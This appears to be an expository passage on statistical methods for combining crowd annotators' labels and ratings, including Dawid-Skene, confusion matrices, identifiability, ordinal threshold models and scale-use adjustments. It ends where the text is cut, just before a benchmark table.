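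Naming a single option can also discard some of what an annotator knows. In *Voting with Limited Information and Many Alternatives*, Chierichetti and Kleinberg (2011) study voters who must identify which of n urns was chosen, where each urn has a different share of blue marbles. Each voter sees one marble from the chosen urn and names an urn. The right urn can win a plurality if voters choose their votes by a suitable random rule, but in the worst case this takes on the order of n³/ε² voters, where ε is the smallest difference between two urns' shares of blue. Since ε is at most 1/(n − 1), this number grows at least as fast as n⁵, and doubling the number of options requires about 32 times as many voters.

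If voters may divide their vote among several urns, the factor n³ disappears, and the number of voters needed is about the number of marbles a single observer would need. Annotators usually have much better evidence than one marble, so the fifth power is a reason for caution about fine distinctions but should not be expected in ordinary labelling.

### Confusion matrices

The symmetric-error model has one number per annotator. A confusion matrix instead gives the probability of every answer for every true option. Suppose an annotator who classifies errors in chatbot replies has this one:

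| True answer | Answers "number" | Answers "person" | Answers "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| number | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| person | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| none | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The analyst compares the probabilities in an answer's column to see how strongly that answer supports one possibility over another. "Person" is 50 times as likely when the error is a wrong person as when there is no error (0.50 against 0.01). "None" is only about 3 times as likely when there is no error as when the error is a wrong person, because this annotator misses many such errors. A single weight could not express both ratios.

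Each row adds up to 1, so an annotator has K(K − 1) free parameters. That is 2 for a yes/no question (the sensitivity and specificity of the previous section), 12 for four options and 20 for five. Estimating them takes many answers. If someone labels 100 items drawn equally from five classes, each row is estimated from only 20 items. If the true error rate is 10 percent, its estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, even when the analyst knows every correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a compromise with K parameters, in which each true option has its own accuracy but errors are still spread evenly over the wrong options.

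A confusion matrix describes mistakes that depend on an item's class, such as taking places for persons, but not mistakes that arise because a particular item misleads everyone. Suppose 20 percent of "place" items are misleading, and annotators independently answer "person" 90 percent of the time on these and never on other "place" items. Each annotator's confusion matrix then gives "person" a probability of 18 percent when the truth is "place". If errors were independent given the true class, three annotators would all make this mistake on 0.6 percent of "place" items. They actually do so on 14.6 percent, 25 times as often.

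### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

If the analyst knew the true answers, estimating the confusion matrices would be a matter of counting. If the analyst knew the matrices, finding the most likely true answers would be a matter of multiplying probabilities. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, an early use of a general method called expectation-maximization, alternates between the two:

1. For each item, set the probability of each option to the share of annotators who chose it.
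2. Estimate each annotator's confusion matrix by counting answers. An item that has a probability of 0.67 of being "place" counts as 0.67 of a "place" item. Average the probabilities over all items to estimate how common each option is.
3. For each item and each option, multiply the option's frequency by the estimated probability that each annotator would give the answer he or she gave. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
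4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In symbols, let q_j(k) be the current probability that item j belongs to class k, and let d(k) be the frequency of class k. Step 2 estimates the probability that annotator i answers a when the truth is k as

A_i(k, a) = (sum of q_j(k) over items where i answered a) / (sum of q_j(k) over all items i labelled)

and step 3 sets q_j(k) in proportion to d(k) times the product of A_i(k, a_ij) over the annotators, where a_ij is the answer that i gave to item j.

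Here is one round on five made-up items.

| Item | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Vote shares | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | number | number | number | number 1 | number 1 |
| 2 | person | person | person | person 1 | person 1 |
| 3 | place | place | person | place 0.67, person 0.33 | place 0.80, person 0.20 |
| 4 | place | place | person | place 0.67, person 0.33 | place 0.80, person 0.20 |
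| 5 | place | number | person | 0.33 each | place 0.57, person 0.29, number 0.14 |

Item 5 is a three-way tie. To update it, the analyst needs the chance that annotator 2 would answer "number" if the truth were "place". The "place" probabilities of items 3, 4 and 5 add up to 1.67, and annotator 2 answered "number" only on item 5, which contributes 0.33. The estimate is 0.33/1.67, or 0.2. The other entries follow in the same way, and the products for item 5 are

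- place: 0.33 × 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.067
- person: 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.17 × 1 = 0.033
- number: 0.27 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.017

where the first factor is the option's frequency and the others belong to annotators 1, 2 and 3. Dividing by the total gives "place" a probability of 57 percent. Annotator 3 seems to answer "person" whether the truth is a person or a place, so that vote has a factor of 1 in both rows and does not help "person" against "place". A second round raises "place" to 81 percent on item 5 and 91 percent on items 3 and 4.

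Five items are far too few for real use. Annotator 1 never answered "person" on an item that might be "place", so the estimated probability of that mistake is zero, and no number of other votes could outweigh that zero. Ibrahim and colleagues describe Bayesian versions that put a prior distribution on each row of the matrix. A suitable prior keeps such estimates above zero.

The result also depends on the starting point. Each round improves the fit to the answers or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm may settle on a solution that is better only than nearby ones. If the analyst started by giving every option the same probability on every item, the rows of each annotator's estimated matrix would be identical, and further rounds would change nothing. Starting from the votes avoids this, and Ibrahim and colleagues add that a few known labels can reduce the errors in the estimated matrices.

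In simulations, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found a gain of six to seven percentage points over majority vote. The gain fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points without adversarial annotators.

### What the answers identify

Whether the answers determine a solution is separate from whether the algorithm finds a good one. For a five-option question, two annotators have 40 free confusion probabilities and the option frequencies add 4 more unknowns, but the table of their joint answers supplies only 24 free frequencies. With three annotators there are 64 unknowns and 124 free frequencies. Three annotators supply as many free frequencies as unknowns on a yes/no question but more when there are more options, so their answers can then contradict the model.

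Ibrahim and colleagues explain that three annotators are enough if every option occurs and each annotator's confusion matrix is non-singular, meaning that no row is a weighted combination of the others. This extends the three-annotator identity for yes/no questions. The second condition rules out someone like annotator 3, whose answers are the same for persons and places.

Even then, the answers determine the matrices only up to a renaming of the options. Five options allow 120 renamings, compared with two for a yes/no question. To choose among them, analysts usually assume that annotators pick the true option more often than any particular wrong one.

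Estimates based on triples of annotators require many items that all three have labeled. If each annotator labels a random tenth of 10,000 items, two annotators share about 100 items, but three share only about 10. With five options, two annotators' joint answers fall into 25 cells, with an average of four items per cell. Three annotators' joint answers fall into 125 cells, most of which will be empty. The model is then identifiable in principle, but the estimates are mostly noise.

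*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows that pairs can suffice under stronger conditions. The main added condition is that every option has a specialist, an annotator who almost never gives that answer when it is wrong. Suppose annotator 1 also labelled 200 items that the "person" specialist called "person". Almost all of these items really are "person" items, so annotator 1's answers on them can be used to estimate the "person" row of annotator 1's confusion matrix. If annotator 1 answered "person" on 120, "place" on 60 and "number" on 20, the estimated row is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

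The analyst does not need to know who the specialists are. The items that a non-specialist labels "person" are a mixture of true classes, so annotator 1's answer frequencies on them are a mixture of the rows. The algorithm searches for the extreme points of these mixtures, which are the pure rows. Its error bound has one part that shrinks with the square root of the number of shared items and another that depends on how often the specialists are wrong, which more items do not reduce.

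For a more general version of the method, the conditions amount to two separate groups of annotators, each with specialists in every option. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call this restrictive and prove that one group is enough if the joint answers of every pair are available. When annotators m and n have no items in common, two others, u and v, can bridge the gap. If R_mn is the table of joint answer frequencies for m and n, then

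R_mn = R_mv × (R_uv)⁻¹ × R_un

The bridge requires m and v to share items, as well as u and v, and u and n. It becomes unreliable when annotators barely distinguish two of the options, because R_uv then nearly lacks an inverse, and small errors in its entries cause large errors in the result. Where managers control who labels what, the 2019 paper recommends the simpler approach of giving every pair of annotators some items in common.

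### Splitting one question into several

Annotators who cannot choose among several options may be able to answer simpler questions. *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2013) gives the example of a dog that is a Pekingese, a Mastiff, a Maltese or a Saluki. Someone who does not know the breeds can still say whether the dog is small, which separates the Pekingese and Maltese from the other two, and whether it has a snub nose, which separates the Pekingese and Mastiff from the Maltese and Saluki.

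These two answers identify the breed, but a mistake in either gives the wrong breed. An error-correcting code adds redundancy. For each breed, the analyst lists the answer each annotator should give, then chooses the breed whose list differs from the actual answers in the fewest places. A missing answer does not harm the comparison, because it adds the same amount to every breed's count.

If six of twelve annotators answer the size question and the other six answer the nose question, three wrong answers about size produce a tie. A third question that separates the Mastiff and Maltese from the Pekingese and Saluki prevents this tie if four annotators answer each question. Any two breeds then differ on two of the three questions, which account for eight of the twelve answers. After any three mistakes, the answers collected differ from the true breed's correct answers in three places and from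 every other breed's in at least five. However, a third question that people can answer is hard to find, because no obvious visible feature divides the breeds that way.

In simulations by Vempaty and colleagues, codes gave slightly fewer errors than majority vote with four classes and ten annotators. The gap generally widened with more classes and annotators. The majority vote also combined yes/no answers, deciding each binary digit of the class number separately.

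On real data, the code gave no gain on average. The test used six sets of 100 texts. Ten people rated each text for an emotion on a scale from 0 to 100, which was then divided into eight intervals. The code had lower error rates for joy, sadness and surprise, the same rate for anger, and higher rates for fear and disgust. For disgust, the rate rose from 20 to 26 percent. Averaged over the six sets, both methods were wrong 38.3 percent of the time. Because the annotators gave numbers and never answered yes/no questions, the experiment could not test the main reason for splitting questions, which is that simpler questions may produce better answers.

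Simpler questions would have to raise accuracy considerably, because each yes/no answer carries less information. Suppose an annotator choosing among four equally common breeds is right 60 percent of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other three. If the breeds are split into two pairs and the annotator picks a breed but reports only its pair, the report is right 73 percent of the time. One bit is the information in a perfectly reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. Naming the breed provides 0.40 bits, while reporting the pair provides only 0.16. The simpler question would have to raise accuracy from 73 to about 85 percent to provide as much information per answer as the original.

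### When several options are correct

All of these methods assume one true option per item, but a chatbot reply can misstate both a number and a person. If annotators must choose one kind of error, "number" and "person" are both correct, and the correct votes are divided between them. If 33 of 100 annotators choose "number", 33 choose "person" and 34 choose "none", the most common answer is "none", which is wrong, even though 66 annotators chose a correct answer.

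Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, prove that when a question has up to ℓ correct options, the option with the most votes can be wrong once a share 1/(ℓ + 1) of the votes is wrong. That share is one half for one correct option, one third for two and one quarter for three. Two annotators can also disagree and both be correct. The Dawid-Skene algorithm assumes only one true option per item, so it would count one of them as mistaken and lower that person's estimated reliability.

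Collecting more single answers may not reveal which options are acceptable. Consider two cases adapted from an example by Hanneke and colleagues. In the first, "number" is acceptable for every reply, along with either "person" or "place" depending on the reply. In the second, "person" and "place" are acceptable for every reply and "number" never is. If annotators give the same sequence of answers in both cases, using only "person" and "place", even unlimited answers cannot distinguish the two cases. Asking whether "number" would also be acceptable for one reply would distinguish them, as would asking annotators to mark every option they consider reasonable.

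## How should answers on an ordered scale be combined?

Suppose five annotators rate the accuracy of a chatbot's reply from 1 to 5, and their ratings are 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The mode, or most common rating, is 1, the median is 3 and the mean is 2.8. The best summary depends on how heavily the analyst counts large errors relative to small ones.

| Summary | Ratings that differ from it | Total distance to the ratings | Total squared distance |
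|---|---|---|---|
| Mode (1) | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| Median (3) | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Mean (2.8) | 5 | 7.2 | 12.8 |

The mode minimizes the number of mismatches with the annotators' answers, the median minimizes the total distance to them, and the mean minimizes the total squared distance. Under squared distance, one error of four levels counts as much as 16 errors of one level, so a single careless answer can move the mean a long way. On a scale from 0 to 100, the ratings 0, 70, 72, 74 and 75 have a median of 72 but a mean of 58.

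The mode ignores the order of the levels. Three of the five annotators rated the reply 3 or higher, but a plurality vote treats their ratings as three unrelated answers, so the two 1s win. The Dawid-Skene model also ignores order. It does not assume that 4 is closer to 5 than 1 is, so it can learn that an annotator often gives a 4 when the truth is 5 only from enough examples of that confusion.

### Means depend on the numbers attached to the levels

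In the Apollo example, renumbering the levels changed which reply had the higher mean, while the medians kept their order. The same can happen with three annotators who rate reply A 3, 3 and 3, and reply B 1, 2 and 5. A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.67, but if the analyst calls the top level 10 instead of 5, B's mean rises to 4.33 while A's stays at 3.

The reason becomes clear from the share of ratings above each level.

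| | Reply A | Reply B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 1 | 1/3 + 1/3 | +1/3 |
| Above 2 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |
| Above 3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Above 4 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The difference between the means is the sum of the entries in the last column, each multiplied by the size of the step to the next level. When every step is 1, the sum is +1/3. Relabelling the top level as 10 makes the last step 6 and the sum −4/3. If all the nonzero entries had the same sign, no relabelling that kept the levels in order could reverse the ranking. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) derives the corresponding test for regressions.

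Analysts often choose between the median and the mean based on how many levels the scale has. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of truthfulness ratings, describes the median as the correct summary for ordinal scales. It accepts the mean for a 101-level slider on the grounds that such a scale is very close to an interval scale.

### The dispute over happiness surveys

Economists have argued about this problem at length because they use ordered answers to compare the happiness of different groups. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, conclude that when surveys ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, the answers do not in general determine which of two groups is happier on average.

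Which group is happier on average can still depend on an arbitrary choice of scale when researchers assume that happiness is a hidden continuous quantity with a normal distribution in each group, as they often do to avoid arbitrary labels. Suppose hidden happiness h has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 in group A, and a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in group B. Group A is happier on average. Replacing every person's h by e^h, and transforming the boundaries between the three answers in the same way, leaves everyone's rank and answer unchanged. But the mean of e^h is e^(mean + variance/2), which is 2.72 for group A and 4.16 for group B, so group B is now happier on average.

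Surveying more people would not show which description is right, because both predict the same answers. Bond and Lang show that such transformations can reverse the ranking unless the two variances are exactly equal. They use these transformations to reverse standard findings in nine prominent areas of happiness research.

One reply is to compare medians instead of means. In the example, the medians are 0.5 and 0.3 before the transformation and 1.65 and 1.35 after it, so group A stays ahead. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) point out in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* that a normal distribution has the same mean and median. The conclusions of the nine areas therefore still hold as statements about medians. However, medians and means measure different things, and the least happy 40 percent of a group could become much more miserable without changing its median.

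Kaiser and Vendrik reply that results reverse only if people use the scale in implausible ways. In one of their examples, from US surveys between 1973 and 2006, the share of "very happy" answers fell by 0.0535 and the share of "not too happy" answers fell by 0.0254 for each unit increase in the logarithm of national income per person. With the labels 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell by 0.028. It would have risen if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times as large as the next step. They concede that a ratio of 2.11 may be plausible, but find that no labelling makes the rise statistically significant. The original fall was not significant either, so this example is a weak test of how easily statistically significant results can be reversed.

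*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Its 2026 revision includes a survey of 1,127 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then moved sliders to show how far apart they considered the eleven levels to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur measured unevenness from 0, where all steps are equal, to 1, where a single step covers the whole range. Their preferred estimate of the average is 0.174, which is the value for a scale with one step about three times as large as each of the other nine.

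They call this mildly non-linear, but it may be less mild than it sounds, since sliders placed at random would average only about 0.3. They also recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing. About 25 percent could change sign if the levels are unevenly spaced to a plausible degree, and about 60 percent could if only the order of the levels counts. The relative sizes of effects were less robust than their signs, so a finding that unemployment reduces life satisfaction is safer than a figure for how much income would compensate for it.

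Evidence from interviews is less reassuring. Fabian and colleagues (2024) interviewed 100 UK residents at length about how they answer life satisfaction questions. Many did not use the top of the scale, and few described their use of it as linear. However, both the interviews and the sliders have the weakness that people may not be able to report accurately how they use a scale.

Another approach is to record response times along with the answers. People tend to answer faster when their view is far from the boundary between two answers, so response times help locate each person's view within a level. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) uses this to rank group averages that the answers alone cannot rank. The method assumes that the relation between speed and distance from the boundary is the same in both groups.

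### Hidden judgements and thresholds

The models in this dispute are also used to combine annotators' ratings. In these models, an annotator forms a judgement on a continuous scale and reports the level it falls into. According to Chen and colleagues, the political scientists McKelvey and Zavoina developed the version with normally distributed noise in 1975 to study votes in the US Congress.

Let t_j be the true value of item j. The annotator's judgement is t_j plus noise with standard deviation σ, and the answer is k if the judgement lies between the thresholds b_(k−1) and b_k. With normal noise,

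P(answer above k) = Φ((t_j − b_k)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Take a five-point scale with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, an item with a true value of 3.2, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, in percent | 4.5 | 19.7 | 37.6 | 28.5 | 9.7 |

Near misses are common and large errors are rare, and the model needs only one noise parameter to express this.

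A rating on a K-point scale is equivalent to answers to K − 1 nested yes/no questions. An annotator who gives a 4 on a five-point scale has answered "yes" to "Is it above 1?", "Is it above 2?" and "Is it above 3?", and "no" to "Is it above 4?". Four unrelated yes/no questions could be answered in 16 ways, but these four can be answered consistently in only five, because anything above 3 must also be above 2.

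For the ratings 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the shares of "yes" answers to whether the rating is above 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 3/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5. A majority vote on each question gives yes, yes, no, no, which is a rating of 3, the median. Adding the shares to the lowest label gives 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, the mean. The median is therefore the result of a set of majority votes, and Condorcet's theorem applies to each of them. Relabelling the levels changes how much each question counts towards the mean, but it does not change the result of any vote.

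Even with normal noise, the answers do not determine the origin or unit of the hidden scale. If the analyst doubles every true value, every threshold and the noise, and then adds 10 to every value and threshold, the probabilities of the answers stay the same. The analyst therefore has to set the scale by convention. Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, use the thresholds in the example above for every annotator. They note that estimating separate thresholds for each annotator would leave the true values unidentified, and the values might no longer be on the same scale as the ratings.

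### Offset, stretch and noise

Annotators do not all use a scale in the same way. In happiness surveys, Bond and Lang tested whether different groups turn feelings into answers by the same rule, and they rejected this in every case they could test. For numeric answers, such as ratings from 0 to 100, a simple model allows for such differences. Annotator i's answer about item j is

x_ij = s_i t_j + c_i + e_ij

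where s_i is the annotator's stretch, c_i the offset and e_ij random noise with variance v_i. A generous annotator has a high offset. An annotator who uses the ends of the scale has a large stretch, and one who stays near the middle has a small one.

Let V be the variance of the true values across items. If the noise is independent between annotators, then

variance of annotator i's answers = s_i² V + v_i

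covariance of annotators i and k = s_i s_k V

The noise affects the variances but not the covariances. The three-annotator identity from the yes/no section therefore works here too:

C₁₂C₁₃ / C₂₃ = s₁² V

This is the part of annotator 1's variance that comes from real differences between items, and the rest is noise. The table shows three made-up annotators, with V = 100 and an average true value of 50.

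| | Stretch | Offset | Noise variance | Mean answer | Variance of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 125 |
| Annotator 2 | 1.5 | −20 | 100 | 55 | 325 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.5 | 30 | 25 | 55 | 50 |

The analyst sees only the last two columns and the covariances, C₁₂ = 150, C₁₃ = 50 and C₂₃ = 75. For annotator 1, the identity gives 150 × 50 / 75 = 100, which leaves 25 for noise. The same calculation gives 225 for annotator 2, with 100 left for noise, and 25 for annotator 3, with 25 left for noise. Annotator 3's answers vary the least, but half of their variance is noise, compared with one fifth for annotator 1.

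The covariances also give the ratio of two annotators' stretches. For annotators 2 and 1, it is C₂₃/C₁₃ = 75/50 = 1.5. Two annotators would not be enough, because even with V fixed there would be four unknowns and only two variances and one covariance to determine them.

Once the analyst has these quantities, they can convert each answer to a common scale as (x_ij − c_i)/s_i and weight it by s_i²/v_i. Suppose the three annotators rate an item 62, 75 and 64. On annotator 1's scale, these ratings become 62, 63.3 and 68, with weights in the ratio 4 to 2.25 to 1. Their weighted average is 63.2, compared with a plain mean of 67 for the original ratings.

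A popular shortcut is to subtract each annotator's mean from their answers and divide by their standard deviation. But the standard deviation reflects noise as well as stretch. Annotator 3's standard deviation is 63 percent of annotator 1's, although the true ratio of their stretches is 50 percent. If the annotators rated different items, the shortcut also removes real differences between the items.

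No amount of rating data can reveal a shift or stretch that all annotators share. Replacing every true value t by 2t + 10, halving every stretch and subtracting five times the old stretch from every offset leaves every answer unchanged. In the table, the analyst has to choose one annotator's scale as the standard, and choosing annotator 2's would give different true values that fit equally well. As with yes/no answers, the analyst also can't tell from the covariances whether everyone is using the scale upside down.

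When annotators err in the same direction, combining their answers may help little. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*, used a data set in which 155 students placed each of 80 household products in one of seven price ranges. The students tended to underestimate the prices, and on average they chose the wrong range 69.5 percent of the time. Five aggregation methods, including majority vote, were still wrong on between 65 and 69 percent of the products.

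Some products with known prices would have exposed this bias. An item whose true value the analyst knows is called an anchor. In the linear model, two anchors with different true values determine the shift and the stretch, apart from noise.

Annotators also need to share items. If annotator 1 gives an average of 60 to one set of replies and annotator 2 gives an average of 50 to another, the second annotator may be stricter or the second set may be worse. Assigning replies at random makes the two sets similar on average, so the analyst can compare the annotators' means. But without shared items, the analyst cannot compute covariances between annotators, and so still cannot separate stretch from noise.

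When annotators differ only in their offsets, a chain of shared items is enough to place them all on one scale. For example, annotators 1 and 3 can be compared if each shares some items with annotator 2. If the annotators fall into two groups with no items in common, the analyst cannot determine the difference between the groups' scales, however many items each group rates.

An offset can reflect a real difference in standards rather than an error. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) asked eight clinicians to rate, from 0 to 100, how valid each of five answers to a psychiatric question was. They collected 657 such sets of ratings on 57 questions and turned them into comparisons between answers, partly to reduce miscalibration. Their model gives each clinician an offset and a slope, and fixes the origin by requiring the scores of the five answers to add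 up to zero. They consider most differences in strictness legitimate, because some experts accept more answers than others. The ratings alone cannot show whether a strict clinician has higher standards or gives lower numbers for the same opinion.

### Central and extreme responding

Annotators with greater stretch have more influence on the mean. Suppose two annotators stay near the middle of a scale from 0 to 100 and each rate reply X 10 points above reply Y. A third uses the whole scale and rates Y 40 points above X. Y then has the higher mean, although two of the three annotators prefer X. If the third annotator's stretch is four times that of the others, all three preferences are equally strong.

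The analyst cannot tell from these ratings whether the third annotator has a stronger opinion or a habit of using large numbers. Reference items, for which every annotator should have the same true answer, can help to separate the two, because differences in the answers must come from how people use the scale or from noise. The true answer need not be known, but without it the items show only how annotators differ from one another, not whether all of them are too generous.

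Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* with about 3,350 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Respondents rated their own wellbeing and answered 18 calibration questions, such as how dark a grey circle was on a scale from 0 to 100. People who gave high numbers on the calibration questions also tended to give high numbers for their wellbeing, and those who spread their answers widely on one set tended to do so on the other. After allowing for noise, one offset and one stretch per person described the differences in how people used the scale well.

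About three fifths of the variance in how people used the scale was common to all kinds of question. A question about a grey circle can therefore correct part of the problem, but not habits that are specific to one subject. Questions closer to the subject might capture those habits. Researchers have used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people's lives, but respondents may fill in missing details from their own lives, and then the true answer differs from person to person.

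Adjusting for scale use hardly affected the estimated relation between life satisfaction and demographic characteristics, but it changed several of the estimates for anxiety. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to where the answers fall on the scale. People's use of the scale differed less around the average life satisfaction rating than around the average anxiety rating. Reference items should therefore cover the part of the scale where most of the real answers fall.

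When some respondents answered again after a median of seven weeks, nearly 90 percent of the variance in stretch persisted, but only about half of the variance in offset did. If annotators behave the same way, an analyst could measure their stretch once but would need to check their offsets repeatedly, for instance by mixing reference items into the work.

A few reference items are not enough to correct an individual's answers reliably. Suppose an annotator rates two items with known values of 30 and 70, with noise of standard deviation 10. The estimated stretch is the difference between the two answers divided by 40. Its standard error is √2 × 10/40, or about 0.35, so someone with a true stretch of 1 could easily appear to have a stretch of 0.65 or 1.35. Benjamin and colleagues found that with few calibration questions, corrected scores for individuals are biased as well as noisy, so they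 estimate corrected averages, variances and covariances for groups instead.

Some people do not fit the linear model at all. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) describes an extension of the threshold model for respondents who use only a few focal values, such as 0, 5 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10.

### Models that combine ordered answers

In 2013, when most aggregation models were for yes/no or multiple-choice answers, Lakshminarayanan and Teh proposed one for ratings, based on the threshold model. In their model, an annotator's judgement of an item is the true value plus normally distributed noise with variance 1/(τ_i δ_j), where τ_i is the annotator's expertise and δ_j is high for easy items. Each annotator also has some probability of ignoring the item and choosing a level at random.

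The model separates expertise from difficulty by comparing patterns of errors. An annotator whose ratings are far from the estimated values on many items gets a low τ, and an item on which many annotators are far from the estimate gets a low δ. Only the product of τ and δ affects the answers, so doubling every τ and halving every δ would change nothing. An assumption about how difficulty is distributed fixes the scale of τ and δ.

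The model was tested on ratings of how relevant web pages were to search queries. The Yandex data set had 40,340 ratings by 51 annotators on a five-point scale, and the TREC data set had 91,783 ratings by 762 annotators on a three-point scale. The table gives the mean squared error against reference ratings.

| Method | Yandex | TREC |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.866 | 0.854 |
| Median | 0.775 | 0.746 |
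| Mean | 0.699 | 0.649 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.706 | 0.698 |
| New model, all items equally difficult | 0.653 | 0.675 |
| New model, separate difficulty for each item | 0.654 | 0.606 |

The first three rows are in the order one would expect under squared error. Modelling difficulty helped only on TREC, and the best version of the new model had about 7 percent less error than the plain mean on each data set. Splitting each rating into nested yes/no questions and treating the answers as independent did worse than majority vote on both data sets, perhaps because one extreme rating then counts as several separate pieces of evidence.

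In another test, Lakshminarayanan and Teh added up to nine fake ratings per item to the Yandex data. The mean, median and majority vote became much less accurate, while the new model was robust. The test favoured the new model because the fake ratings were spread evenly over the five levels, as the model assumes for random answers. Real careless annotators may instead click the same level every time.

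Zhou and colleagues started from confusion matrices instead of a hidden continuous judgement. In their model, the probability that annotator i answers k about item j when the truth is c is proportional to

e^(σ_i(c, k) + τ_j(c, k))

where σ_i describes the annotator's confusions and τ_j the item's (here σ and τ are not noise and expertise). An item can therefore mislead everyone in a particular direction, which the Dawid-Skene model does not allow.

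For ordered levels, the model adds an assumption called adjacency confusability, that people confuse neighboring levels more easily than distant ones. For example, a radiologist is more likely to mistakenly rate a mammogram as malignant if it shows a possible malignancy than if it shows no cancer. The model builds each confusion matrix from the K − 1 ways of splitting the scale into a lower and an upper part. An error of two levels crosses two splits, so it combines the effects of both. If each crossing multiplies an answer's weight by 0.3 and the true level is 3 on a five-point scale, the answers 1 to 5 have weights of 0.09, 0.3, 1, 0.3 and 0.09. The annotator is then right 56 percent of the time, off by one level 34 percent and off by two levels 10 percent. With five levels, this structure reduces the free parameters per annotator from 20 to 8.

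The researchers tested it on the product prices, on 2,665 pairs of search queries and web pages, and on 1,002 photographs of faces whose ages annotators had estimated. They sorted the ages into seven ranges. The figures are again mean squared errors.

| Method | Prices | Web search | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.605 | 0.930 | 0.730 |
| Dawid-Skene | 1.517 | 0.539 | 0.852 |
| Zhou and colleagues, levels unordered | 1.643 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
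| Zhou and colleagues, levels ordered | 1.466 | 0.384 | 0.794 |

The ordered version had the lowest error on prices and web search, but on ages it did worse than majority vote and much worse than the unordered version. Using the order of the levels therefore does not always reduce error, even when the order is as clear as it is for ages. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the poor result on ages.

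In *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), Braylan, Marabella and colleagues model the distances between annotators' answers instead of the answers themselves. This gives partial credit for near misses on any task with a suitable measure of distance, including translations and boxes drawn around objects in images. If five equally weighted annotators give ratings of 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, and distance is the absolute difference between ratings, the rating with the smallest total distance to the others is 3, the median. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) adds a term for cognitive biases to the usual terms for annotators and items.

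*AGORA* (2026) applies a threshold model from 1969, the graded-response model, to ratings by AI judges. Each judge i has a slope a_i and a separate set of thresholds:

P(answer above k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a_i t_j − b_ik))

On a five-point scale, the model has five parameters per judge, compared with 20 free ones in a confusion matrix, which is an advantage when there are few items. It assumes that the true values have a standard normal distribution, which fixes their origin and unit. It also requires every slope to be positive, so it cannot represent a judge who reverses the scale.

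All of these models estimate annotators' reliability partly from how consistent their answers are with one another. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) warns that estimates of ability can be biased against annotators who hold valid minority views. If 20 percent of annotators rate a joke as highly offensive because it is about people like them, a model that assumes one true rating may estimate that they are noisy or have an unusual offset. It would then give their ratings less weight or adjust them towards everyone else's.

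## When does modelling annotators' reliability beat a plain vote or average?

A reliability model can beat a plain vote or average only if annotators differ enough in reliability for unequal weights to change the result, and the analyst can estimate those differences. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) work out when majority vote on a yes/no question matches the best possible rule, which uses the annotators' true error rates.

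If an odd number of annotators all have the same accuracy, whether the truth is "yes" or "no", majority vote is optimal as long as the rarer answer's share of the items is larger than the annotators' error rate. For example, if annotators are right 80 percent of the time, a one-vote majority for "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 4. When "yes" is true for 30 percent of items, this raises the odds from 3:7 to 12:7. When "yes" is true for 10 percent, it raises them only from 1:9 to 4:9, so the best answer is "no" despite the majority.

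Majority vote loses accuracy more easily when annotators make one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose each of three annotators has sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 0.9, and the classes are balanced. One "yes" and two "no" answers give odds of 6 × 0.44 × 0.44, or about 1.2 to 1, in favour of "yes". Majority vote is right 81 percent of the time, and the best rule is right 83 percent of the time.

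Purificato and colleagues found that majority vote and several more complex methods each got 94.2 percent of items right on a set of 500 items with 20 sentiment labels each. On a larger sentiment data set with five labels per item, majority vote got 88.7 percent right, and the best method, which weights each annotator separately, got 91.7 percent right.

### The 2017 benchmark

In 2017 Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods on five data sets. The table compares majority vote with Dawid-Skene. For numeric answers, it compares the mean with the best of the weighted methods. The F1 score combines the share of claimed matches that are real with the share of real matches found. All figures are percentages except the emotion errors, which are in points on the scale.

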